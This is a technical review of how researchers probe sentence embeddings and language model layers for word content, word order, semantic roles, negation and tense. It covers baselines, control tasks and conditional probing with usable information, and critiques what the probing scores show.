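One can estimate the balance from InferSent's scores. The earlier formula for the first-noun rule applies if the share of active sentences is replaced by q, the share of test questions on which the order and role answers agree. If the probe recovers order with accuracy a, and is equally accurate whether or not the two answers agree, the rule's accuracy is aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

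With a = 0.864, a role score of 50.1% corresponds to q = 50.1%. Given the sampling error in 1,000 test items, q could be anywhere from about 46% to 54%. On these assumptions, order was almost useless for predicting role.

If order alone explained the role scores of the encoders that scored 62% to 64%, the same formula would put q between 64% and 67%. InferSent should then have scored about 60% to 62%, well above its actual 50.1%. This is evidence that the other three encoders captured something besides the order of the noun and verb.

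The argument assumes that the role probe can recover word order as accurately as the order score suggests. Ettinger and colleagues describe withholding noun–verb pairs only for the role task. If the order probe's test pairs also appeared in its training data, its 86.4% may overstate its accuracy on new pairs. If that accuracy were only 55%, for example, the rule would score at most 55% even if order predicted role perfectly, and we could infer little about the dataset from InferSent's failure. Ettinger and colleagues have released the datasets, so a researcher could settle the matter by counting how often the two answers agree.

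Even q = 50% would rule out only this one rule. A noun directly before an active verb is often its agent, and so is a noun phrase after "by". The experiment has no task that tests adjacency, so the role scores of 62% to 64% may reflect a combination of such cues. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that these encoders may provide some abstract role information, but none captures role systematically.

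More recent work controls for word order within each group of test sentences. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) uses two active and two passive sentences to put "doctor" in both first and second position as the agent and as the patient. Averaging the results over position removes the effect of order but keeps any difference between the roles.

### Why the negation scores are easier to achieve

The high negation scores, which look like the best evidence of composition in the table, could come from a rule that the negation applies to the next verb. The adverbs between "not" and the verb prevent the probe from relying on adjacent words, but they don't rule out this slightly longer rule. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the encoders had picked up something like it.

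In "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping", the negated verb is "helping", the next verb after "not". If the student is the one not sleeping, "not" comes after "helping" and the next verb is "sleeping". Because only adverbs come between "not" and its verb, choosing the next verb after "not" should always give the right answer. The task therefore only requires knowing the order of "not" and the two verbs.

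The bag-of-words average scored 50.9%, so word content alone does not solve the task. A baseline that knew the order of those three items would score close to 100%, so a high score from an encoder would not be evidence that it represents meaning. A harder test would put another verb between the negation and the verb it applies to, as in "not one of the students who slept helped the professor". The first verb after "not" is "slept", but the negation applies to "helped".

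The negation and role scores are also hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty. The negation probe receives one question word and must generalise to new adverbs, while the role probe receives two question words and must generalise to new combinations of them. InferSent's scores of 97.2% on negation and 50.1% on roles therefore do not show how much better it captures negation.

### A small vocabulary and older encoders

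Ettinger and colleagues defend the 14-lemma limit by arguing that roles and negation depend on sentence structure, not on particular nouns and verbs. The argument is fair for English, where any person named in the sentences can help any other, but less convincing for probes. With so few words, a probe might learn a separate pattern for each one, and those patterns would not extend to a normal vocabulary. The sentences are also short and artificial, so the results don't show how the encoders would perform on ordinary text.

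The encoders are now mainly of historical interest. *Position* (2025), an overview and critique of research on text embeddings, lists skip-thought and InferSent among the models that preceded transformer encoders such as BERT. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes on newer models' embeddings of 23,717 sentences to identify each sentence's subject, verb and object. The probes chose from 77 nouns and five verbs, and all except the object probe for ModernBERT reached near-perfect accuracy.

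Those results show how much more a simple probe can extract from newer embeddings, but subject and object are grammatical positions rather than semantic roles. In "the man was bitten by the dog", the subject is the patient. A probe that identifies subjects perfectly would still need to recognise the passive to identify the agent.

### Entailment pairs that use the same words

*Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) removed the advantage of word content in another way. It tested InferSent on natural language inference, the task InferSent was trained on, using items in which knowing which words appeared gave no clue to the answer. Each item has a premise and a hypothesis. The premise "the woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "the woman is less cheerful than the man" but entails "the man is less cheerful than the woman". The two hypotheses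 have the same words in different orders.

The dataset has three types of comparison, with 14,670 sentence pairs in each. The table shows one adjective, with the premise "A is more cheerful than B".

| Type | Hypothesis that follows | Hypothesis that contradicts | Word average | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | A is more cheerful than B | B is more cheerful than A | 50.0% | 50.37% |
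| More/less | B is less cheerful than A | A is less cheerful than B | 30.24% | 50.35% |
| Not | B is not more cheerful than A | A is not more cheerful than B | 48.98% | 45.24% |

An averaged embedding is the same for both hypotheses, so a classifier using it must give both the same label. "Entailment" or "contradiction" is correct for one of the two, and "neutral" is correct for neither. The classifier therefore scores at most 50%, and less if it ever predicts "neutral". Its score of 30.24% on the more/less type means that it labelled about 40% of the items "neutral" and got half of the remaining 60% right.

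On that type, InferSent beat the average by 20 points without needing any information about word order. A classifier that always answered "contradiction" would have done the same. In *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, an expanded version of the study, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) use this result to criticise treating any improvement over a bag-of-words average as evidence of composition. The fair comparison is with the best possible score from words alone, which here is 50%.

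InferSent's errors followed simple rules. It mostly labelled pairs with identical words as entailments, and pairs that differed by "more" and "less" or by "not" as contradictions. Dasgupta and colleagues found similar patterns in SNLI, the 550,000 sentence pairs InferSent was trained on. Contradictions made up a third of all SNLI pairs but only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs with the most shared words. They made up 61.2% of pairs containing words with opposite meanings and 58.4% of pairs containing a negation.

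InferSent was somewhat sensitive to word order. In the "not" type, it labelled true contradictions as entailments more often than it labelled true entailments correctly. This sensitivity lowered its accuracy, so a system can score below 50% while still making some use of order. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore propose comparing how a system classifies the two orders, as well as counting its correct answers.

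Dasgupta and colleagues test the complete InferSent system, including the classifier it learned in training, whereas Ettinger and colleagues train a new probe on its embeddings. Together, the studies suggest that InferSent's embeddings contain far more word-order information than its own classifier used on these comparisons. The studies are not perfectly comparable, because Dasgupta and colleagues used a version of InferSent with 4,096 dimensions and Ettinger and colleagues used one with 2,400.

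The failure did not come from a basic limit of InferSent's design. When Dasgupta and colleagues trained it from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 comparisons, it scored above 99% on new comparisons and 84.96% on SNLI, close to the original model's 84.84%. Training the original model further on comparisons alone raised its comparison score to 99.8% but lowered its SNLI score to 56.37%.

The new comparisons mostly recombined familiar words, so Dasgupta and colleagues tested unfamiliar ones in the 2019 study. The model trained on both datasets scored 82.0% with nouns it had never seen and 83.2% with random vectors in place of nouns, while the original model scored about 48% on both. Training on both datasets had evidently taught the model a rule that applied beyond the particular words it had seen.

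In one experiment, noun phrases seen only in a different type of comparison caused more errors than entirely new ones. A model scored 95.78% on same-word comparisons containing noun phrases it had never encountered. Another model, which had seen those phrases in training but only in more/less comparisons, scored just 67.71%. It had apparently associated the phrases with the type of comparison in which they occurred.

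A role probe could have a similar problem. Ettinger and colleagues tested familiar nouns and verbs in new pairs. A probe that had learned to associate each noun with the verbs it appeared with in training would do badly on these pairs even if the embeddings encoded the roles. Comparing the probe's accuracy on old and new pairs, using new sentences for both, would show how much the new pairings contributed to its errors on roles.

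## Ten probing tasks and what word content predicts

Conneau and colleagues published ten probing tasks in 2018 and ran them on more than 40 kinds of sentence embedding. Researchers still use the tasks, usually under the name SentEval, after the toolkit that distributes them. The tasks fall into surface, syntactic and semantic groups. A high score on the semantic tasks may not mean that an encoder captures meaning, despite the group's name, because an average of word vectors scored 89.1% on one of them and about 80% on two others. An encoder with random weights did slightly better on all three.

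### The ten tasks

In these tasks, the probe receives only the sentence embedding, without the question words used in the earlier content and order tasks, and chooses from a fixed list of answers. The sentences come from a corpus of books and have 5 to 28 words. Each task has 100,000 training sentences, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing, balanced across the answers.

For the word-content task, Conneau and colleagues took the 1,000 words ranked from 2,000 to 3,000 by frequency and collected sentences containing exactly one of them. The probe has to identify which of the 1,000 words a sentence contains. The list excludes very common words, so words such as "the" can't inflate the score, but the task also doesn't test for "was" or "by", which a reader needs to work out who did what.

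In the length task, the probe predicts which of six equally wide length ranges a sentence falls in. Bigram shift tests for word order. The researchers swapped two neighbouring words in half of the sentences, producing examples such as "What you are doing out there?", and the probe has to identify the altered sentences. It can do so by detecting an unusual pair of neighbours, without knowing which of two given words came first, as the earlier order task required.

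The table describes all ten tasks and gives the baseline scores in per cent.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Most common answer | Length only | Words only | Word average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Surface** | | | | | |
| Length | Range of word counts | 20.0 | 100 | 22.7 | 66.6 |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 0.2 | 97.8 | 91.6 |
| **Syntactic** | | | | | |
| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 | 50.8 |
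| Tree depth | Number of levels in the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 37.1 |
| Top constituents | Sequence of the sentence's largest phrases | 5.0 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 68.1 |
| **Semantic** | | | | | |
| Tense | Past or present main verb | 50.0 | 56.5 | 77.7 | 89.1 |
| Subject number | Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 50.3 | 68.9 | 82.1 |
| Object number | Singular or plural object | 50.0 | 50.1 | 64.0 | 79.8 |
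| Odd man out | Whether a noun or verb is a random substitute | 50.0 | 50.2 | 38.0 | 54.2 |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses are in swapped order | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 54.8 |

"Length only" is a linear classifier whose only input is the number of words. "Words only" is a Naive Bayes classifier, which learns how strongly each word is associated with each answer and combines the evidence. "Word average" is a probe on averaged fastText vectors, which are fixed word vectors like those from word2vec.

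Word content predicts much more than sentence length does. Length predicts almost nothing except itself, partly because the researchers chose sentences for the tree-depth task that break the usual link between length and tree depth.

### Why an average can identify tense

The tense task's training and test sentences have no main verbs in common, so a probe can't pass by memorising that "walked" is past. But sentences usually contain other clues, such as the past-tense "opened" in "she smiled when he opened the door". Conneau and colleagues found that the main verb has the same tense as the majority of the sentence's verbs in 95.2% of the test sentences. A program could therefore score about 95% by counting past and present verbs, without identifying the main verb.

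Naive Bayes can use this redundancy only for verbs it saw in training. It learned, for example, that "sensed" and "announced" go with past sentences and "chuckles" and "frowns" with present ones. Word vectors also encode tense as a general feature, so a probe on their average can recognise a past sentence even when its verbs were not in the training data. This presumably explains the rise from 77.7% to 89.1%.

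Redundancy explains less of the number scores. The subject has the same number as most of the sentence's nouns in 75.9% of cases, but a probe on averaged word vectors scored 82.1%. The extra points may come from words such as "were" and "has", which agree with the subject in number and are also included in the average. Either way, the probe doesn't need information about how the words combine.

A more informative test would use only the exceptions. The main verb's tense differs from the majority in about 480 of the 10,000 sentences in the tense task, and the subject's number differs from the majority in roughly 2,400 sentences in the subject-number task. A probe that relied on the majority would get nearly all of these wrong, while one that found the main verb or subject would do about as well on them as on the other sentences.

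Small differences between high scores also mean little, because an automatic parser produced the labels. When one of the authors checked 200 tense sentences, 85% of the labels were correct. The probe on averaged word vectors scored higher, at 89.1%, so either the sample had an unusually high share of wrong labels or the probe had learned some of the parser's mistakes.

The average scores close to 50% on bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion, no better than guessing, so these tasks are better candidates for testing composition. Naive Bayes scores only 38.0% on odd man out, which is worse than guessing, probably because of how the task was designed. No word used as a substitute in training is a substitute in the test, so a word that signalled an altered sentence in training can appear in the test only in its natural place. What the classifier learned about individual words then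 leads it to the wrong answer.

### What untrained encoders already contain

Conneau and colleagues also tested encoders with random weights. Their main encoder, BiLSTM-max, has the same design as InferSent. The untrained version receives ordinary fastText vectors, but its own random weights are never updated.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on English–French translation | Trained on inference |
|---|---|---|---|
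| Length | 73.3% | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Word content | 88.8% | 58.3% | 87.3% |
| Bigram shift | 70.6% | 73.7% | 65.1% |
| Tree depth | 46.2% | 51.7% | 41.6% |
| Top constituents | 71.8% | 81.9% | 70.5% |
| Tense | 89.2% | 89.5% | 86.7% |
| Subject number | 85.8% | 90.3% | 80.7% |
| Object number | 81.9% | 89.1% | 80.3% |
| Odd man out | 73.3% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| Coordination inversion | 68.3% | 75.4% | 66.8% |

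The translation encoder scores 89.5% on tense, which is well above guessing but only 0.3 points above the untrained encoder, so it is weak evidence that learning to translate teaches an encoder about tense. The gains of 7 points on object number and 10 on top constituents are better evidence that training added something. Inference training lowered the score on all ten tasks.

Random weights can do this well because they mix the word vectors without erasing the differences between them. A recurrent network also multiplies its internal vector by the same random matrix at every step, so a word's effect on the embedding depends on how many steps ago it occurred, which gives the probe some information about position.

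Much of the remaining information was in the word vectors from the start. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran the ten tasks on the transformer BERT and on a copy with every weight random, including the word vectors. At the top layer, the random copy scored only about 62% on tense and 64% on subject number, compared with 89.5% and 84.0% for the trained model. But it scored higher on length, at about 91% compared with 69.5%. Comparing a trained model with random weights over trained word vectors therefore shows what training the encoder added, while comparing it with an entirely random model shows what all the training added.

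The same division appears in applications. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) built several random encoders and tested them on ten benchmarks, including sentiment, paraphrase and entailment. InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points, while replacing random word vectors with pre-trained ones improved the random encoders by 5.4 points. They recommend comparing an encoder with a random one of the same size, because size alone improves scores. For example, randomly projecting 300-dimensional word vectors to 4,096 dimensions before pooling them raised the word-content score from 87.5% to 97.1%.

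Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, similarly found that inference models encoded linguistic properties their training task didn't require. Pre-trained word vectors accounted for a considerable part of this. A high probing score is therefore poor evidence that a model learned a property because its task required it.

The untrained encoder's score of 73.3% on odd man out is harder to accept. Knowing a word's position shouldn't help, because the substitutes can occur anywhere, and Conneau and colleagues suggested that the architecture has some other useful bias. But the encoder labeled 83% of the sentences as altered, including many that seemed normal. The random LSTM that Wieting and Kiela tested scored 49.7%, which is no better than guessing.

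A programming detail might explain the difference. Encoders process sentences in batches, padding shorter ones with zeros to equal length. If an encoder includes the padding when it takes the largest value in each dimension, a zero replaces any negative maximum. Wieting and Kiela found that the original InferSent results had this flaw. In one sentiment benchmark, 91% of the affected sentences had the positive label, so a classifier could use the zeros to predict the label. Wieting and Kiela didn't test whether this also happened on odd man out. Until someone does, the 73.3% shouldn't count as evidence about meaning.

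### How training changes word content

Training often made words harder to find. The BiLSTM-max encoder scored 88.8% on word content before training and the following afterwards:

| Training task | Word content |
|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 87.3% |
| Translation into French | 58.3% |
| Predicting the next sentence | 35.7% |
| Reproducing the sentence (autoencoder) | 17.5% |
| Producing the sentence's parse tree | 10.3% |

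The low score for parse trees makes sense because the trees in that task contain grammatical labels but no words. The high score for inference fits the errors that Dasgupta and colleagues found in InferSent, which relied heavily on shared words and cues such as "not".

The autoencoder's low score is puzzling because it has to reproduce the words that the probe fails to detect. Conneau and colleagues suggest that its embeddings store the words in a complex form that the probe can't easily read. That is plausible, particularly as they used a linear classifier for this task after finding that it consistently beat one with a hidden layer. The autoencoder also learned from proceedings of the European Parliament, while the test sentences come from books, so it may have preserved unfamiliar words less well. This difference in text can't be the whole explanation, because the translation encoders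 learned from the same proceedings and scored over 50%.

A low word-content score may therefore mean only that this classifier failed to detect the words, which complicates using the score as a baseline. A role probe that does well on embeddings with a word-content score of 17.5% might still be using words that the content probe missed.

### Word content and benchmark scores

Conneau and colleagues then compared the probing scores with results on standard benchmarks for sentiment, question type, paraphrase, entailment and similarity. They ranked the embeddings on each probing task and each benchmark and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. Word content correlated positively with every benchmark, while length correlated negatively with most of them. Odd man out and coordination inversion had the most positive correlations after word content.

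They suggest that the benchmarks require little abstract knowledge and that knowing a sentence's words is often enough. The averaged vectors' results support this more directly. The vectors scored 78.2% on a sentiment benchmark, against 79.2% for the BiLSTM-max encoder trained on inference, and 91.8% at identifying subjective sentences, against the encoder's 90.0%. But on SICK's entailment task they scored 78.9% and the encoder scored 84.5%, so some benchmarks are harder to solve from words alone. When averaged vectors do nearly as well as a trained encoder, a high score is weak evidence that the encoder captures compositional meaning.

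The correlation doesn't show that better word content causes better benchmark results. The 40 or so embeddings are not independent, since they come mostly from three architectures and a handful of training tasks. A training task such as inference could preserve word content and separately improve other properties that raise benchmark scores, while parse-tree training could damage both.

Individual comparisons show only a loose connection between word-content scores and benchmark results. Translation training lowered BiLSTM-max's word-content score by 30 points but improved its results on seven of eleven benchmarks. Inference training lowered all ten probing scores but improved results on ten benchmarks and left the eleventh unchanged. Testing whether word content causes better benchmark results would require removing word information from one encoder's embeddings, leaving the rest as intact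 as possible, and rerunning the benchmarks.

The correlations also depend on which encoders researchers include. *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings* (2019) found that, among 11 other encoders, those with better length scores tended to do *better* on the benchmarks. *Vec2Sent* (2020) measured how well a text generator could recover all of a sentence's words from its embedding. Recovery was only weakly related to benchmark results. Plain averages preserved words best but typically did badly on the benchmarks.

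Probing scores also depend on the classifier. Replacing the hidden-layer probe with logistic regression lowered the average's score on the length task from 66.6% to 54.8%. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020) found that such choices can change results greatly, and that logistic regression with 10,000 training sentences gave more stable results than the suite's standard 100,000.

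*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, across 32 transformer models, the syntactic information a probe could extract did not predict how well the models handled targeted tests of syntax.

### Recent uses of the suite

Researchers now use the tasks mainly to compare layers of language models, including some trained on shuffled text. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) translated four of the tasks into French and Chinese and recomputed the labels that change in translation, such as length.

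In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) used five tasks to study why a language model's middle layers best predict human brain activity. They took the last token's vector at each layer of six models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Scores on length and word content fell with depth, while scores on bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion peaked near the middle layers. They interpret the peak as the point where the models build abstract meaning.

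The falling surface scores support their argument by making it unlikely that the other scores rose only because words became easier to read. The choice of tasks also supports it, since averaged word vectors score near chance on all three. But swapped and substituted words also make a sentence less probable, and language models learn to estimate how probable each word is. A probe could therefore detect that a sentence is unusual without any information about its meaning.

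Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found that after word content fell, it generally recovered in part in the later layers of the language models they tested, perhaps because predicting a word requires more specific information about words. The last token's vector can take in that information from the vectors of earlier tokens. So when a vector from a middle layer scores low, the words may still be available elsewhere in the model.

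*Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* introduces an encoder that shows why the surface tasks matter when comparing encoders. The encoder combines word vectors in pairs, following the sentence's parse tree, until one vector represents the whole sentence. The paper compares versions built on GloVe vectors and on vectors from the language models RoBERTa and Llama, each with a plain average of the same vectors.

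| Word vectors | Method | Length | Word content | Subject number | Coordination inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Average | 59.4% | 86.7% | 78.2% | 54.7% |
| GloVe | Recursive | 95.5% | 44.4% | 90.4% | 69.0% |
| RoBERTa | Average | 82.1% | 62.6% | 86.5% | 73.2% |
| RoBERTa | Recursive | 94.8% | 40.9% | 91.6% | 73.9% |
| Llama | Average | 77.7% | 55.6% | 88.4% | 74.9% |
| Llama | Recursive | 93.9% | 25.4% | 90.9% | 72.0% |

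The autoencoder also scored high on length and low on word content in 2018, and the most important part of the new encoder's training is also reproducing text. The researchers treat word content as an outlier and leave it out of their overall average, arguing that 1,000 possible answers make overfitting likely. But the same type of probe scored 89.7% on InferSent's embeddings, so the number of answers can't be the only problem.

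Leaving out the word-content task changes the ranking. Without it, the three recursive versions average 81% to 82%, ahead of the two older encoders, skip-thought at 77% and InferSent at 76%. When the task is included, the recursive versions drop to between 74% and 77%, below both older encoders at about 78%.

The researchers also excluded bigram shift and odd man out, because altered sentences can mislead the parser the encoder depends on. Of the seven tasks left in their average, coordination inversion is the only one on which averaged GloVe vectors score close to chance. On that task, the recursive encoder gained 14 points with GloVe vectors, gained less than one with RoBERTa's and lost almost three with Llama's. The clearest evidence that it captures more than words therefore comes from the version built on GloVe's fixed word vectors, where the baseline had no information about order.

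## Measuring what a representation adds to a baseline

The comparisons so far have mostly subtracted a baseline's score from an encoder's. If a probe on the encoder's embeddings beats a probe on averaged word vectors by ten points, those ten points count as evidence about the encoder. This can mislead if the probe learned part of the task by itself, or if the two probes get different questions right. Control tasks, introduced in 2019, address the first problem, and conditional probing, introduced in 2021, addresses the second.

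### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. Each probe received the contextual vector of a single word, instead of one vector for the whole sentence, and predicted one of 45 tags such as "singular noun" or "adjective". Since most words nearly always take the same tag, a probe could do well by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag.

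Hewitt and Liang measured how easily a probe can memorise by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog", for example, might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

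| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Grammatical links | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

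On part of speech, the probe with the large hidden layer scored 0.1 points higher than the simpler probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one. Its small advantage on the real task may therefore reflect the probe's capacity rather than anything about ELMo. In the grammatical-links task, the probe predicts which word each word depends on, as "the" depends on "dog". The larger probe gained 3.3 points on this task, and Hewitt and Liang think the simpler probe may be unable to extract some of this information. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most common way to limit probes' complexity, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

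Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps the probe guess the tag. It therefore remained unclear which layer contains more information about part of speech beyond what the word itself provides.

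A control score also depends on the representation, because a probe can't memorise tags for words it can't identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore rejects the assumption that a control score depends only on the probe. *Where meaning lives* (2026), a layer-by-layer study of word properties, still uses selectivity as its main measure, comparing linear probes trained on real ratings with probes trained on shuffled ones.

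### When subtraction misleads

Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each. A probe given only the baseline can answer questions 1 to 60, and a probe given only the representation can answer questions 41 to 100. Each probe guesses on its other 40 questions and gets half of them right on average, so each scores 80. A probe given both scores 100, so the representation adds 20 points to the baseline, even though the difference between the two separate scores is 0.

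If the representation were a copy of the baseline, the difference would also be 0, so subtraction doesn't distinguish these cases. But the representation and the baseline together would still score 80.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme hypothetical case, a representation that records part of speech only for words that can have more than one, such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Few words are ambiguous in this way, so the representation would score below plain word vectors when probed for part of speech, even though it supplies the information they lack.

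They solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline joined to the representation, and the other receives it joined to a vector of zeros in the representation's place. The difference between their results is what the representation adds. In the example, the representation adds 20 points if it covers questions 41 to 100 and none if it is a copy.

### Usable information

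Hewitt and colleagues compare the probes' losses instead of their accuracies. A probe gives each possible answer a probability, and its loss on a question is −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct answer. The loss is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for ½ and 2 bits for ¼.

Write Y for the property, R for the representation and V for the family of probes that the researcher allows, such as all linear classifiers. The V-entropy

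H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average loss that any probe in V can reach using R

measures how uncertain the best allowed probe remains about Y. Without any input, the corresponding quantity is H_V(Y), which is 1 bit for a balanced two-way question. The usable information in R is the reduction:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

The conditional form starts from the baseline B:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

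The probe with the blank estimates the first term on the right, the lowest loss from the baseline alone. The other probe estimates the second term, the lowest loss from the baseline and the representation together. In the 100-question example, the loss from the baseline alone is 0 on 60 questions and 1 bit on each of the other 40, an average of 0.4 bits. With both sources the loss is 0, so the representation adds 0.4 bits. Subtracting the loss from the representation alone from the loss from the baseline alone would give 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

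In theory the conditional result can't be negative, because a probe can always ignore R by setting the weights on R to zero. It also can't be smaller than the subtraction result, because adding B to R can't raise the lowest possible loss. But trained probes only approximate that lowest loss, so their results can violate these bounds slightly. For sentiment on ELMo's first layer, the conditional result was 0.17 bits and the subtraction result was 0.18, so differences of about 0.01 bits deserve little weight.

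### What later layers lose

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes, with each model's input word vectors, which don't depend on context, as the baseline. On ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits about part of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the first layer's apparent advantage therefore came from information that the word vectors already provided.

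Hewitt and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, in a version with 12 contextual layers. The table gives, in bits, the highest value for any layer and the value for the last layer, both calculated from their reported losses.

| Property | Subtraction: best layer | Subtraction: last layer | Conditional: best layer | Conditional: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.228 | 0.220 |
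| Type of grammatical link | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.875 | 0.786 |
| Named entities | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.228 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.192 | 0.080 |

When the baseline's score is subtracted from each layer's score, part-of-speech information falls by a fifth between the best layer and the last. When both probes are given the word vectors, it falls by less than 4%. The later layers therefore mostly lose part-of-speech information that is available from the word itself and keep what the context adds. The effect is easy to miss in accuracy, because adding the word vectors to the last layer raises it only from 96.9% to 97.5%.

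The correction makes much less difference for named entities and sentiment. The sentiment result is the closest of the four to a sentence-level test, because the probe averages the vectors of all the words. It still falls sharply in the last layers after the correction, so one can't assume that every decline across layers comes from losing information about the words.

### An illustration with semantic role

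Conditional probing could also test whether an embedding carries information about semantic role beyond what word content and word order provide. The following design is an illustration, not a published result.

Suppose the task is to decide whether the dog does the biting in sentences about a dog and a man. The test set is split equally among actives, passives, sentences like "the dog that bit the man ran away" and sentences like "the dog that the man bit ran away". Each noun comes first in half the sentences of each type. The baseline B records which words occur and which noun comes first, and the representation R is the sentence embedding.

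A probe with a hidden layer can use B to identify the biter in every active and passive sentence, by choosing the first noun unless the sentence contains "by". It can only guess on the relative clauses, because both types have the same words and noun order. Its loss is 0 on half of the set and 1 bit on the other half, so H_V(Y | B) is 0.5 bits. An embedding that recorded only words and noun order would leave the loss at 0.5 bits and add nothing. If a probe could identify the biter in every sentence from the embedding, the loss would fall to 0 and the embedding would add 0.5 bits.

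With linear probes, the same embedding could add a full bit. The first noun is the agent in actives and the patient in passives, but a linear probe has to give noun order a fixed weight, so with the baseline alone it can only guess. Half of the bit credited to the encoder would then come from combining noun order with "by", which the larger probe could do without the encoder.

The definition of the baseline matters just as much. Suppose B also records whether the verb comes after both nouns. It does in "the dog that the man bit" but not in "the dog that bit the man", so the larger probe could solve the whole set from the baseline alone, leaving nothing for an encoder to add. A researcher would have to fix both the baseline and the probe family before looking at the results. The method could then show directly whether the 2018 role scores of up to 64% exceeded what a probe could score from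 words and order alone.

### How much there was to add

In the first version of the illustration, 0.5 bits is also the most that any embedding could add. An encoder that added 0.4 bits would supply 80% of the missing information, but on a test set where only 0.4 bits were missing, the same gain would supply all of it.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, builds this limit into the measurement. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs can reach, the ceiling is the score that the full input can reach, and the gap between them is the headroom. A probe's normalised score is

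(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task for which the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the data became noisier, the headroom between them fell from 0.62 to 0.33 of the variance, and the gain from conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The representation recovered about 95% of the headroom in both cases, so the gain fell because of the noisier data rather than a worse representation.

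The same calculation changes the interpretation of some published results. Earlier researchers had found that probes could predict the coordinates of places from the vectors that the language model Llama-2 computes for their names. Garg found that short letter sequences in the names explained 61% of the variance for places around the world, and that the probes recovered 63% to 77% of the remainder. For places in New York City, the letter sequences explained 33%, and the published probes scored 22% and 36%. Only the worldwide result supports the claim that the model's vectors contain information about location beyond what the spelling of the names provides. Garg had to use a perfect score as the ceiling for these published probes, so the normalised scores are approximate.

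### Whether an encoder can add information at all

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). An embedding is calculated from a sentence, so by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, it can't contain more information about semantic roles than the sentence does. They also show that if BERT gives every word in every context a different vector, its vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentence.

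On this view, a probe that reads a property is no different from one that learns the task. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, because any weaker one underestimates the information in the representation. They compared BERT with plain word vectors and, for part of speech, found more information in BERT in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, they found more in BERT in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%.

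The theorem is correct, but it assumes a reader with unlimited ability. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the original does. Nobody can use that information without the key, so decrypting the document makes it more useful. An encoder can do the same for a limited probe. It can't increase the total information, but it can increase the usable information, because V excludes probes powerful enough to do the encoder's work themselves. Pimentel and colleagues had themselves called for a formal definition of "ease of extraction", and usable information is one candidate. *Before the Choice* (2026), a proposal for studying how language models represent the future, likewise accepts that a model's internal states contain nothing absent from the input, and focuses on how the model organises and uses the information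 they do contain.

### Different texts, different vectors

The claim that BERT loses no information assumes that its vectors are all different. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a similar property for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most large language models. In these models, a token's vector depends only on that token and those before it. They proved that, with probability one, any two different texts give different vectors at their last token.

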